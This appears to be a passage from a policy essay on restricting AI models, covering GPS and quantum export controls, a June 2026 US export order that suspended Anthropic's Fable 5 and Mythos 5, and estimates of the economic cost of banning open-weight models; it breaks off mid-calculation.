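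It is unclear how much civilians lost by going without more accurate GPS in the 1990s. RTI International estimated in 2019 that GPS had produced $1.4 trillion of benefits in ten industries since 1983, about 90% of it after 2010. The estimate covers GPS as a whole and does not isolate the value of the missing accuracy. It suggests that the direct loss in the 1990s was small compared with the later benefits, but useful products might have arrived sooner with a better signal.

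The government could still lift this restriction easily after GPS came into wide use, because it controlled the satellites. It switched the error off for the whole world at once. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, existing receivers improved without modification. The provider of a hosted AI model has similar control over its service, however many customers it has. But users may not trust an operator that can make the service worse at any time. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add the error, partly to reassure GPS users.

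### Quantum computers

In September 2024 the Commerce Department extended export controls to quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines. Stout, a critic of export controls, notes that nobody can yet identify the main commercial uses of these computers, predict how their cost will fall or tell which design will succeed. It was already clear, however, that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and other widely used public-key encryption. Collingridge expected the harms of a young technology to be unclear, but in this case officials could foresee a major harm more easily than the benefits.

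The evidence on the effects of such controls is mostly indirect. Quantum computers are a fairly good target because many need bulky refrigerators and shielding, which officials can trace. Stout cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China, which found that the controls reduced imports of the targeted goods only in the short term. The affected Chinese firms and their suppliers also spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Chinese makers of cooling equipment may already be responding to the quantum controls in the same way. If so, the controls may delay the technology's spread by a few years but also help to create foreign competitors.

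The controls probably do little harm now, since few people have a practical use for a quantum computer. The harm falls mainly on manufacturers that lose foreign customers and on researchers who want to work with colleagues abroad. Later harm could be far greater if, for example, the controls delayed the discovery of an important drug, or close to zero if the machines never become useful.

### Whether it is too late for AI

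It is too late to restrict general language models as a whole before their legitimate uses spread, because the models already have many users, a large industry to defend them, and copies all over the world.

But when a developer finishes training a new model, nobody depends yet on the abilities that earlier models lacked, and only the developer has the weights. If a government delays publication, people can still write letters and translate documents with the models they already have. They lose only the improvement, which is small for many everyday tasks, so delaying a new model harms them much less than withdrawing one they already use.

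Restricting a new model before it has users no longer carries the political advantage of acting early, because the industry already exists. The companies that campaigned for open weights in July 2026 are likely to defend the next open models before anyone uses them.

Officials also know more than the NSA did in 1978. They can study how people used the previous model and test the new one for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes it. Hosted access gives them further evidence, and the developer can end it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its Fable 5 model three days after launch. Officials learn less from hosted access about uses that require the weights themselves, such as work with confidential health records.

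Governments have little time to act on each new level of capability. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access. Open models are also only months behind the best closed ones, so if a government holds back one developer's weights, a comparable model could appear online before the government has learned much.

Suppose that in the earlier example, with a 20% chance of danger, a foreign developer is certain to publish an equivalent model in the second year. Waiting would then deprive users of a year of benefits without preventing the harm, resulting in an expected loss of $6 billion, compared with an expected gain of $4 billion from immediate release. A delay would still be worthwhile if defenders could use the year to cut the possible harm from $80 billion to less than $30 billion. This is plausible for attacks on software, since companies can repair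 flaws once they know about them, but less so for a new virus, because a vaccine could take longer than a year to develop and distribute.

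## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted a general-purpose AI model that was already on sale. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

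### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that block many cybersecurity requests. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations that wanted to defend their software.

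The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It required a licence for any foreign person to access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities in cyberattacks. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

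On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners" that used Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained offline. The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

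Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Anthropic said its own tests showed that several weaker models, some of them from competitors, could produce the same results. If so, the marginal risk was very small, but Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that finding.

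### The legal grounds

The department issued the order under its power to require a licence for a product by sending a letter to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

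The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it odd that officials used a rule about a few countries to restrict people from every country. Programmers in Canada and Moscow alike needed a licence. The department could answer that a Russian agent can open an account from Canada, but the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent.

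The order was also new in treating hosted access as an export, which contradicted the department's earlier opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have this authority, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

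Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. The government's best reply may be that a rival can obtain some of the model's abilities from those answers through distillation. The Harvard essay is sceptical of this argument. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not.

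Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was at least plausible, depending on what the department meant to control. The law applies most clearly to weights, but controlling them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use, say, equipment for cyberattacks. To justify blocking all foreign access on that basis, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters did not stop such answers.

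No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States* it argued that no export classification covers access to hosted models, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported, and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against it in the meantime. It dropped the case once access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No ruling therefore prevents the department from sending a similar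 letter about another hosted model.

### What the order cost

There is no good estimate of what the order cost Anthropic or its customers. The available evidence is individual complaints, forecasts, and sales figures that other events also affected.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This figure probably includes everyone who had access to the model, whether or not they had used it, and very few can have depended on a model that was three days old. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, so an ordinary user lost a very good model for less than three weeks and had a slightly older one in the meantime.

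A few users may have lost more. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It had been building Fable 5 into its products, so its programmers presumably had to stop or redo some work. But a company seeking a quick injunction has to show irreparable harm, so it has a reason to describe the damage in the strongest terms. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models, so the order interrupted an allied government's safety research.

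The restriction on foreign employees could have done harm if it had lasted. Rozenshtein points out that it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the weakness that worried the government. In the longer term, it would have made hiring from abroad much harder for American developers. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order probably didn't last long enough to test that prediction, and the exemption of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign staff work with Mythos 5 again.

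Companies that used the models also faced new legal work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that these companies might have to control access by foreign employees and contractors, and check any internal program that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. A bank with staff in 20 countries would find this far harder than a small American firm.

The timing made the lost sales more serious for Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who argued that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, an 18-day shutdown is about a tenth of it. But Anthropic probably lost much less than a tenth of the revenue, since many customers kept paying for its older models and some probably postponed work until Fable 5 came back.

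The nearest thing to an estimate of the losses is FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compared forecasts from before and after the order. The central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The forecast of its market value three months after going public became more uncertain, with the low end of the range falling from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovering to about $720 billion when the department lifted the order. The estimated chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, but it priced its shares in November 2026, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast. These figures are one forecaster's judgement, not a measurement of losses, but they suggest that the main damage came from the discovery that the government could switch off the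 company's best product at short notice.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That is weak evidence of actual harm, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

It is also unclear how many customers switched to other models and stayed with them. Willison cites July billing data from Ramp, which issues business credit cards, showing that Fable ranked third in spending among Anthropic's models, behind Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. That may be due more to its price, twice that of Opus, than to the shutdown. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% over the summer, but the company had just launched GPT-5.6. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in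 the third quarter, but the order had ended on the last day of the second quarter.

After the order ended, the model was slightly less useful to programmers than before. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around its safeguards in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

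### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

The letter restricted only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Fable 5 was on sale to anyone who signed up. A company that sells specialised software to 100 known firms could have phoned each of them and blocked the foreign ones, but Anthropic could not identify and block all the foreigners among its users in one evening.

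The treatment of Mythos 5 supports this explanation. Its users were few and already vetted, so the government could approve a list of them within two weeks, while users of Fable 5 had to wait until the department lifted the order entirely. This fits the earlier point that officials can restrict a narrow biological model more selectively than a general one.

However, the difficulty came from the number of users and the ease of signing up, not directly from how many uses the model had. A model that only translated would have raised the same problem if it were equally popular. The lack of notice mattered too. With a few months to prepare, Anthropic might have built a system to check identities, which would have let most Americans keep using the model, with some inconvenience and loss of privacy.

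### Why the order ended

The order lasted only 18 days, but that is limited evidence that restrictions on useful models are politically short-lived, because the government got substantial commitments in return for lifting it. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most advanced models before release and to provide computing power for government research. If, as Sacks claims, the order was a last resort against a company that would not fix a problem, then it ended because the company did what officials wanted.

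There is little sign that pressure from users was decisive. Legion sued a week before the department lifted the order, but the talks were already well under way. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington on the first weekend. The first exemption covered Mythos 5, which Legion did not use.

The model's commercial importance may have mattered more. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which Bove notes would have been hard to do comfortably while the government might turn off its models. Both pressures came mainly from investors, who cared because so many people wanted to use the product.

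Anthropic's poor relations with the government make it risky to generalise from this case. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Some observers suspected that the export order was further punishment, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models similarly. But according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. That request, which OpenAI followed without an order, suggests that officials were not concerned only about Anthropic.

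The order also worked only because Anthropic hosted the models and could stop the service within hours, change its filters and turn it back on. The case is therefore poor evidence of how long a restriction on open weights would last.

The order is better evidence on whether hosted access can substitute for open weights. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks a standard process for judging the risks of advanced models and so falls back on blunt tools such as emergency export controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Until there is one, a foreign company that builds its business on a hosted American model could lose access overnight through no fault of its own. It would avoid that risk by running open weights itself.

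## The economic value lost when open weights are restricted

The cost of restricting open-weight models is somewhat easier to estimate than that of the Fable 5 order, because some marketplaces sell open and closed models side by side at published prices. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, calculated that users of open models worldwide would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year if they had to switch to closed ones. The paper's headline figure, $24.8 billion, measures something else. The lower range is closer to the direct cost of a ban, but it leaves out some important uses of open weights, and the market has changed a lot since 2025.

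### The parts of the loss

The forgone value of a restricted item is what its users would have gained from it minus what they gain from the best remaining substitute. If a translation agency earns $50,000 a year with an open model and could earn $48,000 with the next best model, a ban costs it $2,000 a year. The encryption forecasts of the 1990s mostly counted sales that companies might lose, rather than this loss to users.

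For a ban on open weights, the loss to all users together is:

Forgone value = (*g* × *M*) + *S* + (*d* × *C*) + *R*

- *g* is how much more the substitute costs per token, and *M* is the number of tokens that users move to it.
- *S* is the value, beyond what they were paying, that users lose when they stop using AI for a task because the substitute is too expensive or unsuitable.
- *d* is the rise in the price of closed models once their free rivals are gone, and *C* is the number of tokens that people were already buying from closed models.
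- *R* is the value of research and adaptation that people can do only with the weights.

Average prices give a rough estimate of the first term. Nagle and Yue found that in summer 2025 closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. At those prices, moving a trillion tokens from open to closed models would cost users $1.63 million more.

Displaced users, though, would look for the cheapest closed model that can do their task. For someone who sorts complaints with a cheap open model, that replacement would cost far less than some of the models included in the average.

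Some users would stop rather than pay more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1% rise in price cuts use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If the figure were exactly 1% at every price, an eightfold price rise would cut use from a trillion tokens to about 124 billion. Users would pay $0.20 million more for those tokens and lose about $0.28 million of value on the rest, for a total loss of $0.48 million instead of $1.63 million. The loss is smaller because people who stop value the use at less than the new price. The paper's estimate is preliminary and may not hold for such a large price rise.

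How many people stop using AI also depends on where an open model's users came from. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others took users from rivals. People who switched from a closed model to an open one could presumably switch back, but people who started using AI only because an open model was cheap might stop.

The third term could easily be larger than the first. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a theoretical model in which cheap open models lead a closed developer to cut its prices for mid-range customers, who might otherwise leave. A ban would remove that pressure. Closed models took about 96% of spending in Nagle and Yue's data, so in the $35.1 billion market they assumed for 2025, a 4% rise in closed-model prices would cost users about $1.3 billion. Much of this would be a transfer from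 customers to the developers' shareholders, so the loss to society would be much smaller than the loss to users.

The fourth term is the hardest to estimate. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face report of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Like other counts of published models, this is weak evidence of their value. Nagle and Yue think the value of open models as a basis for fine-tuning and as a source of knowledge could exceed everything they measured, but they know of no one who has estimated it.

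### How Nagle and Yue reached their figures

From May to September 2025, Nagle and Yue recorded the price and daily use of each model on OpenRouter, the marketplace whose records Aubakirova and colleagues also studied. If several companies hosted the same open model, they used the lowest price. They added scores from four tests: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU Pro (knowledge of 14 subjects), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and LMArena (people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers). Websites often list the same model under different names, so the researchers matched the names with software and checked the most heavily used models by hand.

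Open models processed about 21% of tokens but brought in only 4% of revenue, although they scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA. The average time for an open model to match the best closed model on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap between open and closed models to competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

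They next looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower on a test than some open model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 0.67 on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million tokens, while the open model Qwen 235B scored 0.75 and cost $0.18. Yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. For each week from June to August, the researchers simulated moving all use of such closed models to better and cheaper open ones. When several open models qualified, they chose the one with the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of the two, with a separate simulation for each rule. Total simulated spending fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%.

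To turn this into a worldwide figure, Nagle and Yue needed the size of the whole market for model use sold by the token, of which OpenRouter handles about 1% or less. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that backs OpenRouter, had estimated spending at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue fitted an exponential curve to these two figures, which gave $35.1 billion for all of 2025. The $24.8 billion is 70.6% of that.

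| | Change in total spending | Worldwide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model users move to better, cheaper open models | Falls by 57–80% | $20.1–28.1 billion saved |
| Open-model users move to closed models at least as good | Rises by 1.0–3.5% | $350 million–1.23 billion more paid |

The market estimate is shaky. It relies on an exponential curve, which implies that spending more than tripled from the first half of 2025 to the second. In the paper's appendix, a straight line through the same data gives a market of $21.2 billion, and a power-law curve gives $24.9 billion. With those totals, the median saving would be about $15 billion or $18 billion, respectively. Two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, gave larger markets of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. All these figures assume that OpenRouter's customers are typical, which Nagle and Yue call a very strong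 assumption.

The $24.8 billion is what users of closed models could have saved by switching to open ones. Even if the figure is right, a ban would not take that amount from anyone immediately, but users would lose the chance to save it later. Part of it is probably not a real saving. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may stay with closed models because these are more reliable in ways the tests miss, because rebuilding a product around another model is expensive, or because an established supplier offers legal recourse. A bank that pays extra for a contract it can enforce is buying something of value. Other customers may be mistaken. For example, some organisations told the researchers they feared that foreign operatives could intercept their queries to a foreign-trained model even if they ran it on their own computers.

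In the reverse calculation, open models disappear and each user moves to the cheapest closed model with an equal or better score. Total spending would then rise by 1.0 to 3.5%. Since open models took about 4% of revenue, their users' bills would rise by roughly 24% to 84%. That is serious, but far less than the eightfold gap between average prices suggests, because many open models had a cheap closed alternative, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

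The estimated cost therefore depends heavily on which substitute users are assumed to choose. If everyone moved to a closed model of average price, the cost in the same $35.1 billion market would be about $8 billion to $10 billion. Demirer and colleagues also report that open models are 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence. This is compatible with the reverse calculation if each level of intelligence includes a few cheap closed models as well as many expensive ones.

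### What the reverse calculation leaves out

Nagle and Yue could count only the tokens that people bought through OpenRouter, which leaves out models that people run on their own machines. This is probably the most serious omission. Researchers who must keep health records on their own computers, for instance, cannot substitute a closed model at any price. Without open weights, their work would take longer or they would have to abandon studies.

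They also left out fine-tuned models. Suppose an insurer has trained an open model on thousands of its own claims. A closed model that matches the original open model on every test may still be worse at the insurer's claims, and the insurer would have to repeat the fine-tuning with whatever tools the new provider offers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay on the release of that model, argues that almost every business could eventually build specialised agents on open models. It predicts that this will take a long time, so a count of current use would miss most of the benefit.

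The calculation excludes chatbot subscriptions and image and video generation. It also holds the prices of closed models fixed, although Nagle and Yue think competition from open models probably keeps those prices down.

Other simplifications make the estimate too high. It assumes that everyone would keep using as many tokens as before, when some would stop. It also assumes that all open models would become unavailable. Under a ban on new releases, users could keep running existing models, so their losses would start at zero and grow each year as those models fell behind. If a ban covered only Chinese models, users could also switch to American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma or Nvidia's Nemotron.

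A complete and effective ban on open weights would probably have caused a total loss in 2025 above the range of $350 million to $1.23 billion, because people who run or adapt models themselves have the poorest substitutes. It is unclear whether the loss would have been twice as high or 20 times as high. A ban on new releases alone could well have caused a first-year loss below the range.

### Usage and prices in 2026

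*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives more recent figures for OpenRouter. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared total use with use of the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four companies (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
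| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The remaining 77% in July included closed models from other companies, but open models must account for much of the change. Aubakirova and colleagues had put the open models' share at about a third in late 2025. Some of the savings that Nagle and Yue described as unrealised had apparently become real by mid-2026, and a ban would take them away. Taboga gives the example of Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

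The direct cost of a ban has therefore probably risen. If open models processed all of the other 44.8 trillion tokens a week, and each million tokens would cost 10 cents more on a closed model, OpenRouter's customers alone would pay $233 million more a year under a ban. That is more than Nagle and Yue estimate they spent there in total in 2025.

Multiplying the old range by the growth in open models' share would still be wrong. Token share is a poor measure of revenue share, since open models had 21% of tokens but 4% of revenue. OpenRouter's traffic also grew about a hundredfold in 18 months. If many of the new customers came for cheap open models, OpenRouter now represents the wider market less well than it did.

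Prices have changed too. Taboga reports what it cost to run the same large set of tests on several models in July 2026:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 |
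| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 |

The last column is the better guide to a job's cost because models differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on these tests, twice the median. A user who switched from Kimi K3 to GPT-5.6 Sol would pay 41% more for the same work and get a somewhat better and much faster model, while one who switched from GLM-5.2 to Grok 4.5 would pay 10% less. For other users, the price gap is still very wide. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A new estimate would have to rematch each open model with its cheapest closed substitute at current prices.

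The loss on any particular task should shrink over time because closed models are getting cheaper. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the price of GPT-4-level ability fell by about 90% in the first 16 months. A user who could not afford the closed substitute this year might be able to next year. But if competition from open models caused part of that fall, a ban would slow further price declines.

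### Why larger totals do not measure the loss

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) gives a much larger figure for ordinary software. It estimates that widely used free software is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it, based on what they would have to spend if the software did not exist and each company had to write its own version. Writing everything only once would cost about $4.15 billion, so nearly all of the $8.8 trillion comes from the assumption that many companies would repeat the same work.

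This method would give absurdly high figures for AI models. Taboga cites an estimate that the computing used to train Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B cost about $170 million. If 10,000 companies used that model and each had to train its own copy, the "replacement cost" would be $1.7 trillion. In practice, almost all of them would rent a closed model instead. A company that finds the closed model just as good would lose at most the extra price. The $8.8 trillion is also the cost of rebuilding software that programmers created over decades, so it is not comparable with an annual loss.

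The total value of AI to its users is also a poor guide to the value lost when open weights are restricted. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots such as ChatGPT give consumers $97 billion of value beyond what they pay. ChatGPT runs on closed models, so its users would still get that value if open weights were banned.

### When rules about openness lower welfare

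Developers might react to a rule by changing their prices or no longer offering a model, but these estimates mostly assume they would not. Two formal models include such reactions, but they cover rules that require or reward openness, so they apply only indirectly to a ban.

In the model by Xu and colleagues, a developer licenses an AI model to a company that adapts it into a product. The developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. A product of quality *Q* costs the company *cQ*²/(1 + *η*) to build, where *c* is a constant and *η* is the degree of openness, so openness makes adaptation cheaper. In a second period, a rival developer offers another model. Whatever the first developer has published also makes the rival's model easier to adopt, but the company has gained experience with the first model that it cannot use with the rival's. The company stays with the first developer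 if this experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the rival.

When experience matters a great deal, the developer charges the low fee at first so that the company will use the model heavily and have a reason to stay. If a rule requires full openness, the company will leave in the second period whatever the developer does, so the developer charges the high fee in the first. The product is then worse in the first period but better in the second, when the rival's model is easier to adapt.

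The rule can raise or lower total welfare, which is the sum of the gains to both developers, the company and its users. One of the paper's numerical examples sets *c* at 1, the fees at 0.5 and 2.5, and the company's revenue per unit of use at 5. If the strength of the experience effect is 0.26, the formulas give a first-period quality of 5.4 without the rule and 3.1 with it, while second-period quality rises from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare falls by about 3%. If the strength is 0.25, the rule raises welfare by about 6%. Xu and colleagues call the harmful case an "openness trap", and with these numbers it occurs only in a narrow range.

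A ban on open weights would reduce openness. At a given fee, less openness makes adaptation more expensive, the product worse, and rivals harder to adopt. In this model, a ban would therefore tend to reduce welfare unless the developer cut its fee enough to compensate. The effect might be smaller in practice, since openness in the model includes documentation and tools that a ban on weights would still allow.

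*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a penalty on models that fall below a required level of openness. If the penalty is too small to make the developer open the model, it only adds costs, leaving both the developer and the company that adapts the model worse off. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer releases nothing. But if the original model is weak, a well-chosen penalty can benefit both companies, because the developer opens the model, the other company improves it, and they share more revenue.

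A ban on publishing weights could also lead some developers to stop offering their models. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that Chinese companies publish weights partly because few customers would pay for a Chinese model that trails the leaders (reproduced in onusoz, 2026). If he is right, some developers who could not publish would have little to sell, and their users would lose the model instead of getting it through hosted access.

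Neither formal model includes harm from misuse, which a government would have to set against these losses.

### Whether free models deter investment

A ban might also bring an economic gain that the formula for forgone value leaves out. In the same post, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage spending on the chips and data centres that better models require. In a clarification reported by cloudmagazin (2026), Ball said that open models spread existing abilities about as fast as closed ones but slow the development of new ones. OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, so it would benefit if governments accepted this argument.

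The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after running costs until a free equivalent appears, and nothing after that. A six-month lead earns the developer a $1 billion profit, but a three-month lead results in a $2 billion loss, and a developer who foresaw that loss would not train the model. The average lead on GPQA shrank by about that much between early 2024 and early 2025.

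Stout replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are worth the price, and that customers who switch to free ones have decided the extra ability is not worth paying for. Stout also points to Linux, the free operating system, which copied many functions of Windows and macOS and became a foundation for Android and much of cloud computing. Companies found other things to sell, such as data, applications and distribution.

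This reply is only partly convincing. Customers may want next year's model and still refuse to pay for this year's once a free equivalent exists. Developers must pay the large cost of training before they sell anything, so a better model can go unfunded even when everyone wants it. Governments grant patents on drugs for much the same reason. Linux is also an imperfect comparison because programmers can improve it a little at a time, while a leading model requires an expensive training run.

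Stout is more persuasive on the claim that China is dumping, or selling below cost to destroy foreign competitors. A company that does this normally plans to raise its prices later, and it is hard to see how a developer could do so after giving its weights away. It could withhold the weights of its newer models, as Meta did with Muse Spark in 2026 after releasing its Llama models openly. But customers could still use the old weights, which would limit what any developer could charge for a slightly better model.

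The evidence so far counts against the strongest version of Ball's argument. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model nearly as good as the best closed ones. Taboga found that weekly use of the four American companies' closed models then grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, a rough measure of spending on AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga thinks closed developers kept their customers partly because people buy a complete service, with tools, support and enough computers to run it. Moonshot had the weights of Kimi K3 but paused new subscriptions within days because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

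Market prices also suggest that investors did not expect a collapse. When Kimi K3 appeared, futures linked to Anthropic's and OpenAI's value fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which had fewer other businesses to rely on, fell by 35% and 17%. Taboga warns that company earnings reports and fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices that week.

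None of this rules out a weaker effect, since investment might have grown even faster without open models, and the number of tokens can grow without profits growing. The Interconnects essay, which favours open models, agrees with Ball that they leave closed developers with less profit to reinvest and less money from investors. But it argues that this is good, because slower progress gives society more time to adapt and leaves less power with a few companies. People who want to restrict weights for safety reasons may also dislike that a ban would speed up the most advanced models.

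Users would pay for any gain in investment. A ban can increase developers' profits only if customers pay closed developers more than they otherwise would, either because they switch from open models or because closed prices rise. A ban that barely changed what customers pay would therefore do little for investment. The first and third terms of the forgone value already include these extra payments.

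An American ban on open weights would help American developers less than a worldwide ban would. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that companies are building American data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services worldwide. But customers in Brazil or Indonesia could still download Chinese models for free, so American developers would face the same competition there.

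## When a large benefit still does not justify release

Even if open weights save their users billions of dollars a year, a particular model could still be too dangerous to publish. The savings go to people who translate, write code or sort complaints, while the harm from misuse would fall mostly on people who never used the model. A government deciding on a release therefore has to add up the benefits and the harms separately, counting breadth of use only toward the benefits, and then compare the totals.

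Because nobody can withdraw published weights, the harm can also continue for as long as attackers find the model useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some of the contributors work for Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, so this argument does not come only from companies that sell closed models.

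### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model now instead of in six months is worth $0.6 billion to its users, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If *B* is the benefit, *H* the cost of the catastrophe and *p* the probability that early publication adds, early publication pays on average only if:

*B* > *p* × *H*

Release breaks even when *p* equals *B*/*H*, which here is 0.6 percentage points. If early publication raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 2.5%, expected harm rises by $0.5 billion and the release has a net benefit of $0.1 billion. If the chance rises to 3%, expected harm rises by $1 billion and the release has a net loss of $0.4 billion.

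The break-even point changes with the other two inputs, which are also invented:

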